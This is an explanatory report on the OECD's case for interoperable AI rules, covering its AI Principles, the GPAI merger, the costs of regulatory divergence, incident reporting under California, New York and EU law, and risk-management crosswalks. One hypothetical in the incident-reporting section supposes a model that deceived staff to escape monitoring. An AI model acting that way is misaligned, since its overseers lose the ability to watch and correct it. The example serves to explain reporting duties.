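# The OECD's case for interoperable AI rules

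## The OECD's AI Principles and what "interoperable" means in them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Governments use it to compare policies and agree on common standards in fields from tax to privacy. It has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016. It holds that countries may keep different AI rules so long as the rules can work together, and it calls such rules "interoperable". In May 2024 ministers added the word, without defining it, to the passage on regulation in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

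The OECD's members include the United States, Japan, Korea, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Türkiye and most European Union states. The EU itself also takes part in the OECD's work. China, India, Brazil and Russia are not members.

The OECD's Council, where the member governments sit, can issue Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. A government that signs up to a Recommendation makes a political commitment, and the others expect it to do its best to carry the text out. The pressure to do so comes from reporting, because an OECD committee must tell the Council how implementation is going within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD post on the 2024 update, defends this non-binding approach on the ground that countries differ in culture and economic make-up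 and need to adapt the principles at a manageable pace. But it also means that a government can sign and then pass an AI law quite unlike its neighbours' without breaching any obligation.

The largest jurisdictions regulate AI differently. The European Union has a single binding regulation for all sectors, the AI Act. It sorts systems by risk, bans a few uses and places duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, and its provisions take effect over several years. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute as of late 2026. Federal agencies apply existing law and publish voluntary guidance, and several states have passed their own AI laws. China issues binding rules for particular kinds of service, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and requires many providers to file their algorithms with the state.

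### From the 2019 text to the 2024 revision

Work on the Recommendation began in May 2018, when an OECD committee agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society joined it. The Council adopted the text on 22 May 2019. The 36 countries then in the OECD signed, and so did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. The OECD calls any government or body that has formally committed to the text an "Adherent", whether or not it is a member.

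The text has two halves. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who play an active part in building or running AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

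The second half contains five recommendations to governments on research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. People often refer to all ten as the OECD AI Principles.

In November 2023 the Council changed only the definition of an AI system. The new definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The drafters added "content" so that the definition clearly covered generative AI. They also allowed for objectives that are not explicitly stated and for systems that keep changing after release. Lawmakers elsewhere, including the EU's, have since adopted the definition.

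The broader revision came on 3 May 2024, after a five-year review. Ministers added passages on disinformation, on the ability to override or shut down a system that misbehaves, on environmental sustainability and on responsible business conduct. They also added the sentence about interoperable governance, citing the growing number of AI policy initiatives worldwide.

### Reading paragraphs 2.3 and 2.5

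Paragraph 2.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers the policy environment. Until May 2024, it asked governments to ease the passage of trustworthy AI from research into use, to consider controlled experiments in which firms could test systems, and to review their regulations to encourage innovation and competition. It did not address how one country's rules fit with another's. The 2024 revision kept all three requests, put "interoperable governance" into the heading and added one sentence. That sentence asks governments to adopt "outcome-based approaches" that leave flexibility in how to reach a goal, and to co-operate "within and across jurisdictions" on interoperable governance, "as appropriate".

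An outcome-based rule fixes a result and leaves the method open. A regulator might require that lending software treat equally creditworthy applicants alike, without prescribing a statistical test. Two countries that regulate this way can accept different methods for the same result, so a firm may be able to satisfy both with one method, unless each regulator measures the result in its own way. "Within" jurisdictions extends co-operation to regulators in a single country, such as those of two American states, or a privacy authority and a bank supervisor. "As appropriate" leaves each government to judge when co-operation is worthwhile. The sentence sets no deadline or minimum, and nobody could use it to show that a government had failed to comply.

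The OECD's AI Principles place interoperability among the measures for getting AI into use, alongside innovation and competition, rather than among the principles on safety or rights.

Paragraph 2.5, on international co-operation, is older. Since 2019 it has said that governments should promote "consensus-driven global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI". A technical standard is a published common method, for example for testing or documenting a product. Here "interoperable" describes the AI, as it does when engineers apply it to programs that can exchange data, whereas in 2.3 it describes laws and policies. Together, the paragraphs suggest that countries can have different laws but should share the technical methods underlying them.

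The Council defined five terms at the start of the Recommendation (AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders), but interoperability is not one of them. The closest thing to an official definition is in the OECD's (2024) report to ministers a week before the revision. It describes interoperable frameworks as "compatible and able to address common policy and practice challenges", and distinguishes this from technological interoperability. That description does not appear in the Recommendation, and "compatible" is vague. *Evolving with innovation* uses a different phrase, regulations that are "different but not conflicting". This is a low standard, because two rules can avoid conflict and still require a firm to do every piece of work twice.

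### Interoperability, harmonisation and mutual recognition

A more useful definition is that rules are interoperable when they differ but are similar enough in their terms, steps or evidence for a firm or regulator to reuse work done for one under another. Interoperability in this sense is a matter of degree. It differs from harmonisation, in which jurisdictions adopt the same rule. Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rule, or the results of another's tests, as sufficient under its own.

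For example, suppose countries A and B both require a bias test before employers may use software to shortlist job applicants. Country A compares how often the software shortlists men and women, and the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher. Country B compares how often the software rejects qualified men and qualified women, and allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points.

If the two countries harmonise, they both use one test, say A's. Firms then have only one pass mark to meet, but B gives up its check on wrongful rejections.

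Under mutual recognition, A and B keep their own tests, but B lets in any product that has passed A's, so a firm from A tests only once. Applicants in B then deal with software that nobody has checked for the error B cares about, so B must trust A's judgement of what fairness requires. In a narrower version, which requires less trust, B insists on its own test but accepts results from laboratories that A has approved. The firm must still meet B's standard, and its only saving is not having to use a second laboratory.

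If the countries make their rules interoperable, each keeps its own test and pass mark, but officials agree on who counts as an applicant, what "qualified" means, which records a firm must keep and how it should report them. The firm collects its data once and does two calculations. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 50 in each group are qualified. The software picks 50 men, of whom 44 are qualified, and 42 women, of whom 40 are qualified. The selection rates are 25% and 21%, and 21 divided by 25 is 0.84, so the product passes in A. But the software wrongly rejects 6 of the 50 qualified men (12%) and 10 of the 50 qualified women (20%). The gap is 8 percentage points, so the product fails in B.

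The firm has avoided a second round of data collection and paperwork. It still cannot sell in B without changing its software, because A and B disagree about what makes a selection fair, and shared records do not resolve that disagreement.

The OECD does not always distinguish these terms. *Evolving with innovation* uses "harmonisation" to describe countries adopting shared definitions while their regulations remain different, which is interoperability in the sense used here. The post also credits the definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle with laying the groundwork for interoperable rules. They provide part of that groundwork. A shared definition helps A and B agree that the hiring software is an AI system and falls under both laws, but it does not determine which test the software must pass.

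### Making national policies comparable

Governments need to know what others have done before they can bring their rules closer together. The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, a public website at OECD.AI, in February 2020 to provide this information. Twice a year it invites an official in each participating jurisdiction to report new policies through a structured survey, with fields for the type of policy instrument, the budget and the groups it targets. Because every government fills in the same fields, users can compare policies of the same type across countries, such as regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision). The OECD also sorts entries by the recommendation they serve. By early 2024 the Adherents had reported 400 initiatives on digital infrastructure and more than 200 on skills and jobs.

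In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Its successor, the Policy Navigator, covers over 1,300 from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to the OECD post that introduced it. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) added an index that measures each country's progress in implementing the Recommendation.

This compares policies by their catalogue entries. Countries A and B would each have an entry for "bias testing in recruitment", with the same tags, and a reader would have to consult the two laws to find that their pass marks differ. The entries also come largely from the governments whose policies they describe. The evidence that the principles have drawn countries together has a similar weakness. Several Adherents told the OECD in a questionnaire for the 2024 review that the principles foster interoperability, but they were assessing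 their own commitment, and the OECD counted only seventeen responses to one question, when there were 46 Adherents. Some respondents said the principles were hard to turn into practical measures, and several wanted the OECD to translate them into technical standards and certification.

### The merger with GPAI, and who is outside

Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 as a separate initiative to bring governments and researchers together on AI projects. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed, and the members had to choose between moving the secretariat and merging with the OECD's own AI work. They chose to merge, and GPAI (2024) announced the merger in the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024, as a partnership of all OECD and GPAI countries based on the OECD Recommendation.

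GPAI's executive council had approved the founding terms a week earlier in a concept note (GPAI, 2024). All members have an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. A Plenary of all members meets at least twice a year, decides by consensus, and approves the work programme, the publications and the admission of new members. A Council of ministers gives general direction. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals but does not make decisions. GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network merged into one body, which now has more than 500 people. The secretariat stayed at the OECD, and the partnership works under OECD rules of procedure.

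This is a gain for countries such as India and Senegal, which now have the same say as the United States over the partnership's AI reports and tools. But they have no seat on the OECD Council, which alone adopts and revises the Recommendation.

The OECD (2024) put the founding membership at 44 countries. GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia when ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the European Union. The Plenary held its fifth meeting that June, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Every existing member has to agree to admit a new one, which must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it actively advances AI that respects human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year.

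The Adherents are a slightly different group. The OECD (2024) counted 47 at the time of the revision: its 38 members, eight other countries and the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). That should make 48, but the OECD's overview page still gives 47. India, Senegal and Serbia came into the partnership by a different route, having accepted GPAI's founding terms, into which the drafters had copied the OECD principles word for word.

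| Countries outside the OECD | Adherent to the Recommendation | Member of GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt, Peru, Romania, Ukraine | Yes | No |
| India, Senegal, Serbia | No, but accepted a copy of the principles | Yes |
| China, Russia | No | No |

China is the most important absentee. It did not sign in 2019, as Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted, and it has since joined neither the Adherents nor GPAI. Its only link to the text is through the G20, the group of large economies to which it belongs. In June 2019, the G20's leaders met in Osaka and welcomed a set of AI principles that their officials had drawn from the OECD's. China has therefore endorsed the OECD's principles only indirectly, and in their 2019 wording, which predates the request for interoperable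 governance by five years.

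## Why the OECD treats divergence as a cost

The OECD's case against avoidable divergence is older than its work on AI. It grew out of research on trade in goods such as seeds, wine and vehicles, whose exporters often face a different set of rules in each market. The argument has four steps:

1. **Differing rules impose costs on firms and regulators.** The OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, Sheehan (2025), in *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, warned of high compliance costs, barriers to using AI systems across borders and lost innovation. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* adds enforcement costs, which fall on governments.
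2. **Part of the difference is unintended and serves no policy aim.** The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation and Trade* (2017) accepts that some differences reflect local conditions and preferences. It attributes others to regulators who work in isolation and pay little attention to rules abroad.
3. **Governments can remove that part without weakening protection.** The same 2017 report draws this conclusion about some of the costs, but not all.
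4. **So governments should co-operate to remove it.** Paragraph 2.3 of the OECD's AI Recommendation asks for such co-operation in general terms. Sheehan described the goal as compatibility between legal frameworks and ruled out full harmonisation.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, because without them premise 1 would count against any rule that a neighbouring country lacks. Yet the OECD developed both for regulation in general, and Sheehan's speech does not separate accidental differences between AI laws from deliberate ones.

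### Three kinds of cost

The OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) divides the costs of divergence into three types, which the 2017 report also uses. Information costs come from finding out what a foreign rule requires, and they rise when rules are obscure as well as when they differ. Specification costs come from changing the product or how a firm makes it. Conformity assessment costs come from proving that the product complies, for example through tests and certificates.

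A company that makes hiring software and sells it in countries A and B pays specification, information and conformity assessment costs. Shared definitions and records would lower the last two, but not the specification costs.

The OECD's 2016 framework uses game theory to work out how far two countries should align their rules. Each government wants a rule close to its own ideal, but its country loses trade when the two rules are far apart. In a simple version with invented numbers, country A's ideal is 0 on a scale of strictness and country B's is 10. Each country's loss is the square of the distance between its rule and its ideal, plus half the square of the gap between the two rules.

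| How the governments choose | A's rule | B's rule | Gap | Loss to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Each knows the other's rule and adjusts its own | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 18.75 |
| They negotiate the lowest joint loss | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 |

Most of the gain here comes from each government knowing what the other is doing. That share depends on the numbers used, but the OECD also finds that exchanging information can bring large gains while regulators keep the final say. Negotiation adds a little more, because each government then counts the costs that its rule imposes on the other. The gap between their rules never closes because the two countries want different things, so the OECD's model supports Sheehan's refusal to aim for identical rules.

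The framework also explains why the OECD wants to move quickly on AI. Changing an established rule takes governments money and effort, which can cancel out the gain from trade, so co-operation is most worthwhile on new technologies. Under the framework, the country with the smaller market will usually change its rules more.

### Reporting one incident to several regulators

California and New York both regulate developers of "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours. The amended act became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York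 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday a developer finds strong evidence that its model, outside any test, has deceived staff to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California and New York both count this as a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A report sent to both states by then also meets California's deadline. Both laws allow the developer to amend the report if it later learns more. Both also require it to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

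The two states define an incident in almost the same words, and both ask for the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The remaining compliance costs are smaller. The developer must file with California's Office of Emergency Services and again with an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, through whatever channel each sets up, and its lawyers must keep checking that the laws still match. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that New York's regulators can write further rules themselves, whereas in California a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

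Each state can partly remedy double reporting by designating a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's, though New York would still require a copy of each federal report. This is a form of mutual recognition, but neither law extends it to the other state or to a foreign government.

The European Union sets different deadlines and uses a different definition. Its AI Act has one reporting regime for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and another for the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers of these advanced models can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice.

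| Regime | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice, most advanced models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European Commission and national authorities |
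| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 if the incident may have caused a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |

The deadlines for the code come from AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, and those for Article 73 from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. New York's 72-hour limit is not always the strictest. The EU calls for a first report within two days for some incidents, and both American states require an alert within 24 hours for imminent danger.

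The definitions matter more. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the EU code treats the theft as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, while California and New York do so only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The developer must assess the same event twice and may reach opposite answers. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) sought to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's common reporting framework "wherever possible". That could bring the definitions closer, but it would not shorten California's deadline or change who receives the report.

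### How large the costs are

In 2017 the OECD said the size of the trade costs of divergence was "largely unknown" and likely to vary widely by sector. It does not appear to have published an estimate for AI since then.

The most specific AI figures come from *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting a US risk-management guide to Canadian rules. It draws on 15 organisations (ten of them public bodies), each of which had to satisfy about four jurisdictions. Handling each jurisdiction separately took 192 to 256 person-hours per AI system of medium complexity and produced three to five sets of documents whose content overlapped by 60–70%. Organisations that needed outside experts paid $45,000 to $75,000 per system. Organisations also missed an average of 15% of requirements, so the duplication may have reduced compliance as well as adding work and expense.

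These figures give a rough idea of what interoperability could save. If the document sets for four jurisdictions are equally long and share 60–70% of their content, writing the shared part once avoids 45–53% of the drafting. But the sample is small, and *SCITUS* presents the figures as a baseline for judging its own framework, so they are weak evidence about AI firms in general.

Evidence from other fields is better, but it measures different things:

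- **Goods.** The OECD's *Trade Costs in Regulatory Co-operation* (2017) surveyed governments in 12 co-operation schemes and found that they rarely quantified trade costs. Joining an OECD seed certification scheme raised a country's seed exports by more than 8%, although some of this trade came at the expense of countries outside the scheme. Governments most often credited lower costs to accepting each other's rules as equivalent or recognising each other's conformity checks.
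- **Data.** The OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* estimates that world GDP would fall by 4.5% if every country fully restricted data flows. It would also fall, by nearly 1%, if every country abolished its rules on data flows, because people would trust digital trade less. Open flows with safeguards would raise it by 1.77%.
- **Cybersecurity.** The OECD's *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations* (2026) cites a US government consultation in which some security chiefs said that compliance took 30–50% of their time. It also cites a forecast that one EU cybersecurity law would cost €31.2 billion a year.

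None of these numbers transfers directly to AI. The 4.5% figure is for a near-total halt to data flows between countries, which is far more severe than a mismatch between two safety laws. The €31.2 billion is the cost of complying with a single law, and firms would pay much of it even if every country had the same law. The security chiefs' hours also include compliance work that would remain under a common rule. The data study's second result is the most relevant, because it shows that the loss of trust from removing regulation can outweigh the savings in trade.

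*The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, addresses AI more directly. It links non-binding AI provisions in trade agreements to trade gains of about 12%. However, those provisions also cover data flows, and digital trade may already be growing in the countries that sign them.

Business groups are more confident that the costs are high. CCIA, a lobby for technology companies, argues that a US government contractor might have to certify one model for California and another for New York, and would pass the expense on to taxpayers. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of more than 150 technology companies, has urged OECD members to make regulatory alignment a core aim. In July 2026 Paula Goldman of Salesforce credited the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework with reducing fragmentation, in a post listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page.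 These companies deal with the rules daily and know where the duplication is. But a company saves money when a difference between rules disappears, even if a legislature had a good reason for that difference, so business support is evidence for premise 1 but little evidence for premise 2.

### Which differences are accidental

*Regulatory Convergence in Preferential Trade Agreements* notes that regulators may differ because they want different things, because they choose different methods for the same aim, or because they do not know what others are doing. Premise 2 clearly applies to differences caused by ignorance of other countries' work. It applies to differences of method only if the methods protect people equally well, and it does not apply to differences of aim.

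According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), New York City requires employers to measure how often a hiring tool selects people from each demographic group. Colorado's law, as it stood in spring 2026, required an impact assessment but named no measure, while the EU required attention to bias in datasets without defining fairness. A tool that meets one jurisdiction's rules may not meet another's. It can be hard to tell how much of this divergence comes from different ideas of fairness and how much from vague rules, which officials could clarify by publishing guidance together.

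New York's 72-hour deadline looks deliberate. The state amended its act to bring it closer to California's and copied the incident definition, but kept a much shorter deadline. Faster reports give officials more time to act, though they contain fewer established facts. A developer would save little work if New York moved to California's 15 days, because it would still have to write the report.

The OECD's 2026 cybersecurity paper acknowledges that the causes of divergence "often reflect legitimate domestic priorities", but argues that sensible national choices can add up to a system too complicated to work well. That is a reason to look for savings in forms and definitions, but it does not show that the choices were accidental.

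### Whether convergence weakens protection

Some duplicate reporting can be removed with almost no loss of safety. The OECD describes an EU proposal that would let firms report a cybersecurity incident once, through a single entry point. Latham & Watkins report that the Commission's draft guidance would also reduce duplicate reporting for some providers of high-risk AI. Those in sectors with equivalent reporting duties would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. Both ideas fit premise 3, because regulators would still receive the information.

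New York's amendment is a less reassuring example. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The cut brought the act closer to SB 53 but did not save developers any reading, redesign or paperwork. The OECD's argument therefore does not support it, although politicians can easily present it as part of the same alignment.

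The OECD counters that divergence can also weaken rules. In its 2026 cybersecurity paper, it warns that firms may move operations to the least demanding jurisdiction, and that governments may then lower their standards to attract them, though it also notes that strong security can give a firm a competitive advantage. Interoperability alone would not stop governments from lowering their standards, since countries that share definitions and forms can still set very different requirements.

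A further objection is that common rules spread mistakes. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made this argument about banking in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). Under the Basel accords, most large economies used similar rules for how much capital banks must hold against different assets. Romano argued that this pushed banks around the world into similar strategies, so an error by regulators could endanger all of them at once. She proposed letting countries depart from the accords under international review. The 10^26 threshold may be a parallel in AI law. If a dangerous model needs less computing power than that, neither California's law nor New York's would cover it.

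Diversity also lets governments learn from one another, as Digital Policy Alert's *Policy areas per OECD Principle* suggested after comparing eleven AI rulebooks. But they can only learn from different rules if they measure the results in the same way, so the OECD's shared definitions help the case for diversity. California and New York count the same incidents under different deadlines, and both must publish anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Officials could then use the summaries to test whether a 72-hour limit brings earlier warnings or just less detailed reports.

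Academic writing on AI tends to treat regulatory diversity as a trade-off. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes a "benign fragmentation" in which countries keep rules that suit their values. This arrangement works best when compliance is cheap and economies of scale matter little. Economies of scale do matter in frontier AI, but large developers can easily afford a second incident report. The burden is heavier for small firms that sell hiring or medical tools in many places, and another ProMarket article argues that divergent rules may drive some of them out of foreign markets. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to weigh the cost of fragmentation against the risk that firms exploit the weakest regime, and predicts continued fragmentation with occasional bursts of co-operation because countries see too much at stake to accept foreign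 rules.

### The US government's objection

The Trump administration accepts much of premise 1 at home. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order against a "patchwork" of state AI laws and told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. The administration disagrees with the OECD about premise 4, particularly about what international co-operation produces.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) lists the OECD, the United Nations, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks. It supports co-operation between like-minded countries, but criticises too many of these efforts for promoting burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or for coming under the influence of Chinese companies. The last criticism applies better to other bodies, since China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. Under the plan, US officials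 are to press for the US approach inside international organisations. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The OECD can answer that its Recommendation binds nobody and leaves each country to write its own laws. That makes it easier for the United States to stay involved, but limits what the OECD can do about a difference in rules that the United States wants to keep. The OECD Council adopts Recommendations by agreement among its members, so the United States can block a stronger text without leaving the organisation.

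## Matching the steps of different risk-management frameworks

A risk-management framework is a set of steps an organisation follows to find, assess, reduce and monitor the risks of its AI systems. Governments, standards bodies and international organisations have each written their own, using different terms. The OECD has tried to make these frameworks interoperable by showing that they describe largely the same work. Where frameworks share a step, a firm can carry it out once and reuse the records.

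### Define, assess, treat and govern

The OECD's four common steps come from the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023). The OECD's *Steering AI's Future* (2025) lists them:

1. Define the system's scope and context, the actors involved and the criteria for judging risk.
2. Assess the risks to individuals, in aggregate and to society.
3. Treat the risks by ceasing, preventing or mitigating harm, in proportion to the risk.
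4. Govern the whole process.

In the define step, the maker of the software that shortlists job applicants writes down that employers will use it to decide whom to interview, notes who has a stake in the result, and sets a criterion. If the maker uses country B's criterion, the software may not wrongly reject qualified women much more often than qualified men.

The maker then assesses the software. An applicant who is wrongly rejected loses an interview. Across all applicants, the gap between men and women is again too wide for B. And if most employers in an industry buy the same product, some people may be rejected everywhere they apply, which no single employer's data would show.

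The maker could treat the problem by retraining the software or having recruiters review the applications it rejects, and then repeat the test. Governing the process means putting a named manager in charge, keeping the test records, and testing again after release because the jobs and applicants will change.

All of this depends on the criterion the maker chose at the start. The same software passes country A's test, so the maker has nothing to treat there. The OECD's framework requires a criterion but lets the user choose it, so countries with different ideas of fairness can all accept the framework.

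### The 2023 comparison

The OECD planned to map existing and emerging frameworks onto these four steps. The candidates included work by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the engineers' association IEEE, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU, the Council of Europe and UNESCO. *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, by the OECD economist Caira (2023), described the method. Staff would record differences in concepts and terms, look for gaps, and use the results to write guidance for companies. They also planned to check how well certification schemes matched OECD standards.

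The OECD published the results later that year in *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, concluding that all the frameworks it analysed follow a "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent" process. According to *Steering AI's Future*, the frameworks differ in the order of their steps, their intended users, the range of risks they cover and their terminology, but are generally meant to achieve the same outcomes. Most of the differences concern the govern step.

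For example, ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, makes monitoring and review a separate step, whereas NIST includes them in a broader step on internal governance, as the OECD notes in a later glossary. A firm can handle this by filing the same records under another heading. Other governance differences, such as who must approve a release or whether an outsider must audit the firm, are harder to reconcile.

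The OECD's finding is plausible, but its method was likely to produce it because almost any sensible way of handling risk, including a restaurant's food-hygiene plan, fits under define, assess, treat and govern. Comparing steps also misses differences in thresholds, as does the OECD's policy database. *Steering AI's Future* acknowledges a related problem, which is that some technical standards depend on measures that experts have not yet developed or agreed on, such as measures of explainability and safety.

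### The 2026 guidance

The OECD (2026) turned the comparison into advice for companies in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Its digital policy and investment committees approved the text on 26 January 2026, and the OECD released it at the AI summit in New Delhi the following month. The guidance drew on an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society.

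The guidance combines the AI Principles with an older OECD standard, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976. The Guidelines are voluntary recommendations from governments to companies, but the governments have committed to promoting them. Their central idea is due diligence, the process by which a company identifies, prevents, reduces and accounts for harms linked to its operations, products and business relationships.

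The process has six steps, which firms carry out continuously rather than in strict order. For each step, the OECD provides a crosswalk, a table showing which provisions of other frameworks address the same task.

| Step in the 2026 guidance | Closest of the four common steps | Entries in the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Govern | 18 |
| 2. Identify and assess harms | Define, assess | 18 |
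| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate harms | Treat | 17 |
| 4. Track implementation and results | Govern | 15 |
| 5. Communicate what the firm has done | Govern | 17 |
| 6. Provide or co-operate in remediation | None | 7 |

The guidance divides firms into three groups by activity. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, computing power, hardware and capital. Group 2 designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems. Group 3 uses them. For hiring software, a company that labels CVs for use as training data is in Group 1, the software maker is in Group 2, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is in Group 3. A firm can belong to several groups. Most of the practical examples are for Group 2.

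How a firm should respond also depends on its part in the harm. A firm that causes harm should stop doing so and repair the damage. One that contributes should end its contribution, help with the repair and press its business partners to change. One that is linked to the harm only through a supplier or customer should use whatever influence it has.

The OECD illustrates the difference with a company that sells worker-monitoring software to a warehouse operator. The operator has reportedly paid fines for unlawful union busting, and it uses the software to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because it built a product whose intended use was likely to cause harm, added too few safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. If a university obtained the same software for a productivity study and then used it to secretly monitor its own staff, the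 seller would not have contributed, because it had no good reason to expect that use.

### Following step 2 through four frameworks

Employment is on the guidance's list of potentially high-risk uses, with CV-sorting software as the example. Its maker could look up step 2 in the crosswalk and find these entries, among others:

| Framework | Provisions listed under step 2 | Relevance to the hiring software |
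|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Articles 9(2) and 55(1) | Article 9 is binding on makers of high-risk systems. Article 55 covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern 1 and 4, Map 1–5 | Voluntary, and open to any organisation. |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Articles 32, 33 and 35 | Firms must check whether a system is "high-impact" (Article 33) and should try to assess its effect on basic rights (Article 35). Article 32 concerns systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. |
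| Hiroshima Code | Actions 1, 2, 6 and 7 | Voluntary, and written for developers of advanced AI systems. |

The crosswalk saves the maker from searching through four long documents. It also shows that one description of the software, its users and its likely errors could be the starting point for the EU, US and Korean assessments. But the maker still has to work out which provisions apply. Action 7 of the Hiroshima Code, for instance, is about labelling AI-generated content, which has little to do with shortlisting applicants.

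None of the OECD's six crosswalk tables includes NIST's Measure 2, which covers testing a system for qualities such as safety and fairness. The OECD's glossary equates assessing risk with what NIST calls "measuring", yet the crosswalk for step 2 contains nothing from NIST's Measure function, and the one for step 4 includes only Measure 1 and 4. A maker that relied on the tables alone could leave the bias test out of its NIST paperwork.

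The choice of frameworks limits the tables further. They cover frameworks from the EU, the United States, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, as well as international standards and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), but no Chinese framework. China is not an Adherent, but that does not fully explain the omission, because most ASEAN countries are not Adherents either. As a result, the tables do not help a company that sells in both Europe and China compare two of the world's largest regulatory systems.

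The tables' only American entry is NIST's voluntary framework, so they also leave out the state and city laws that apply to hiring tools and frontier models. A firm that wants to compare New York City's bias audit with the EU's data requirements must do so itself.

An online version could fill some of these gaps more easily than a printed table. In July 2023, Caira listed an interactive comparison tool among the OECD's plans. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), the government office that promotes the Guidelines there, said it expected a launch in mid-2026. It is unclear whether the OECD has since released the tool.

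### What counts as a risk

The OECD itself does not claim that provisions in the same table are interchangeable. The OECD warns that the crosswalk "is not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the provisions may vary. It also tells firms not to treat the guidance as "a blueprint for compliance". The OECD's glossary shows why these warnings are necessary, since the frameworks do not agree on what a risk is:

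- NIST and ISO combine the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad.
- The EU AI Act combines the probability and severity of harm to public interests and fundamental rights that EU law protects.
- The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises refer to the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, including harm through a firm's business relationships.

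Suppose the maker of the hiring software knows that it saves recruiters many hours of work, that it wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men, and that a contractor abroad hired people to label the training data under poor working conditions.

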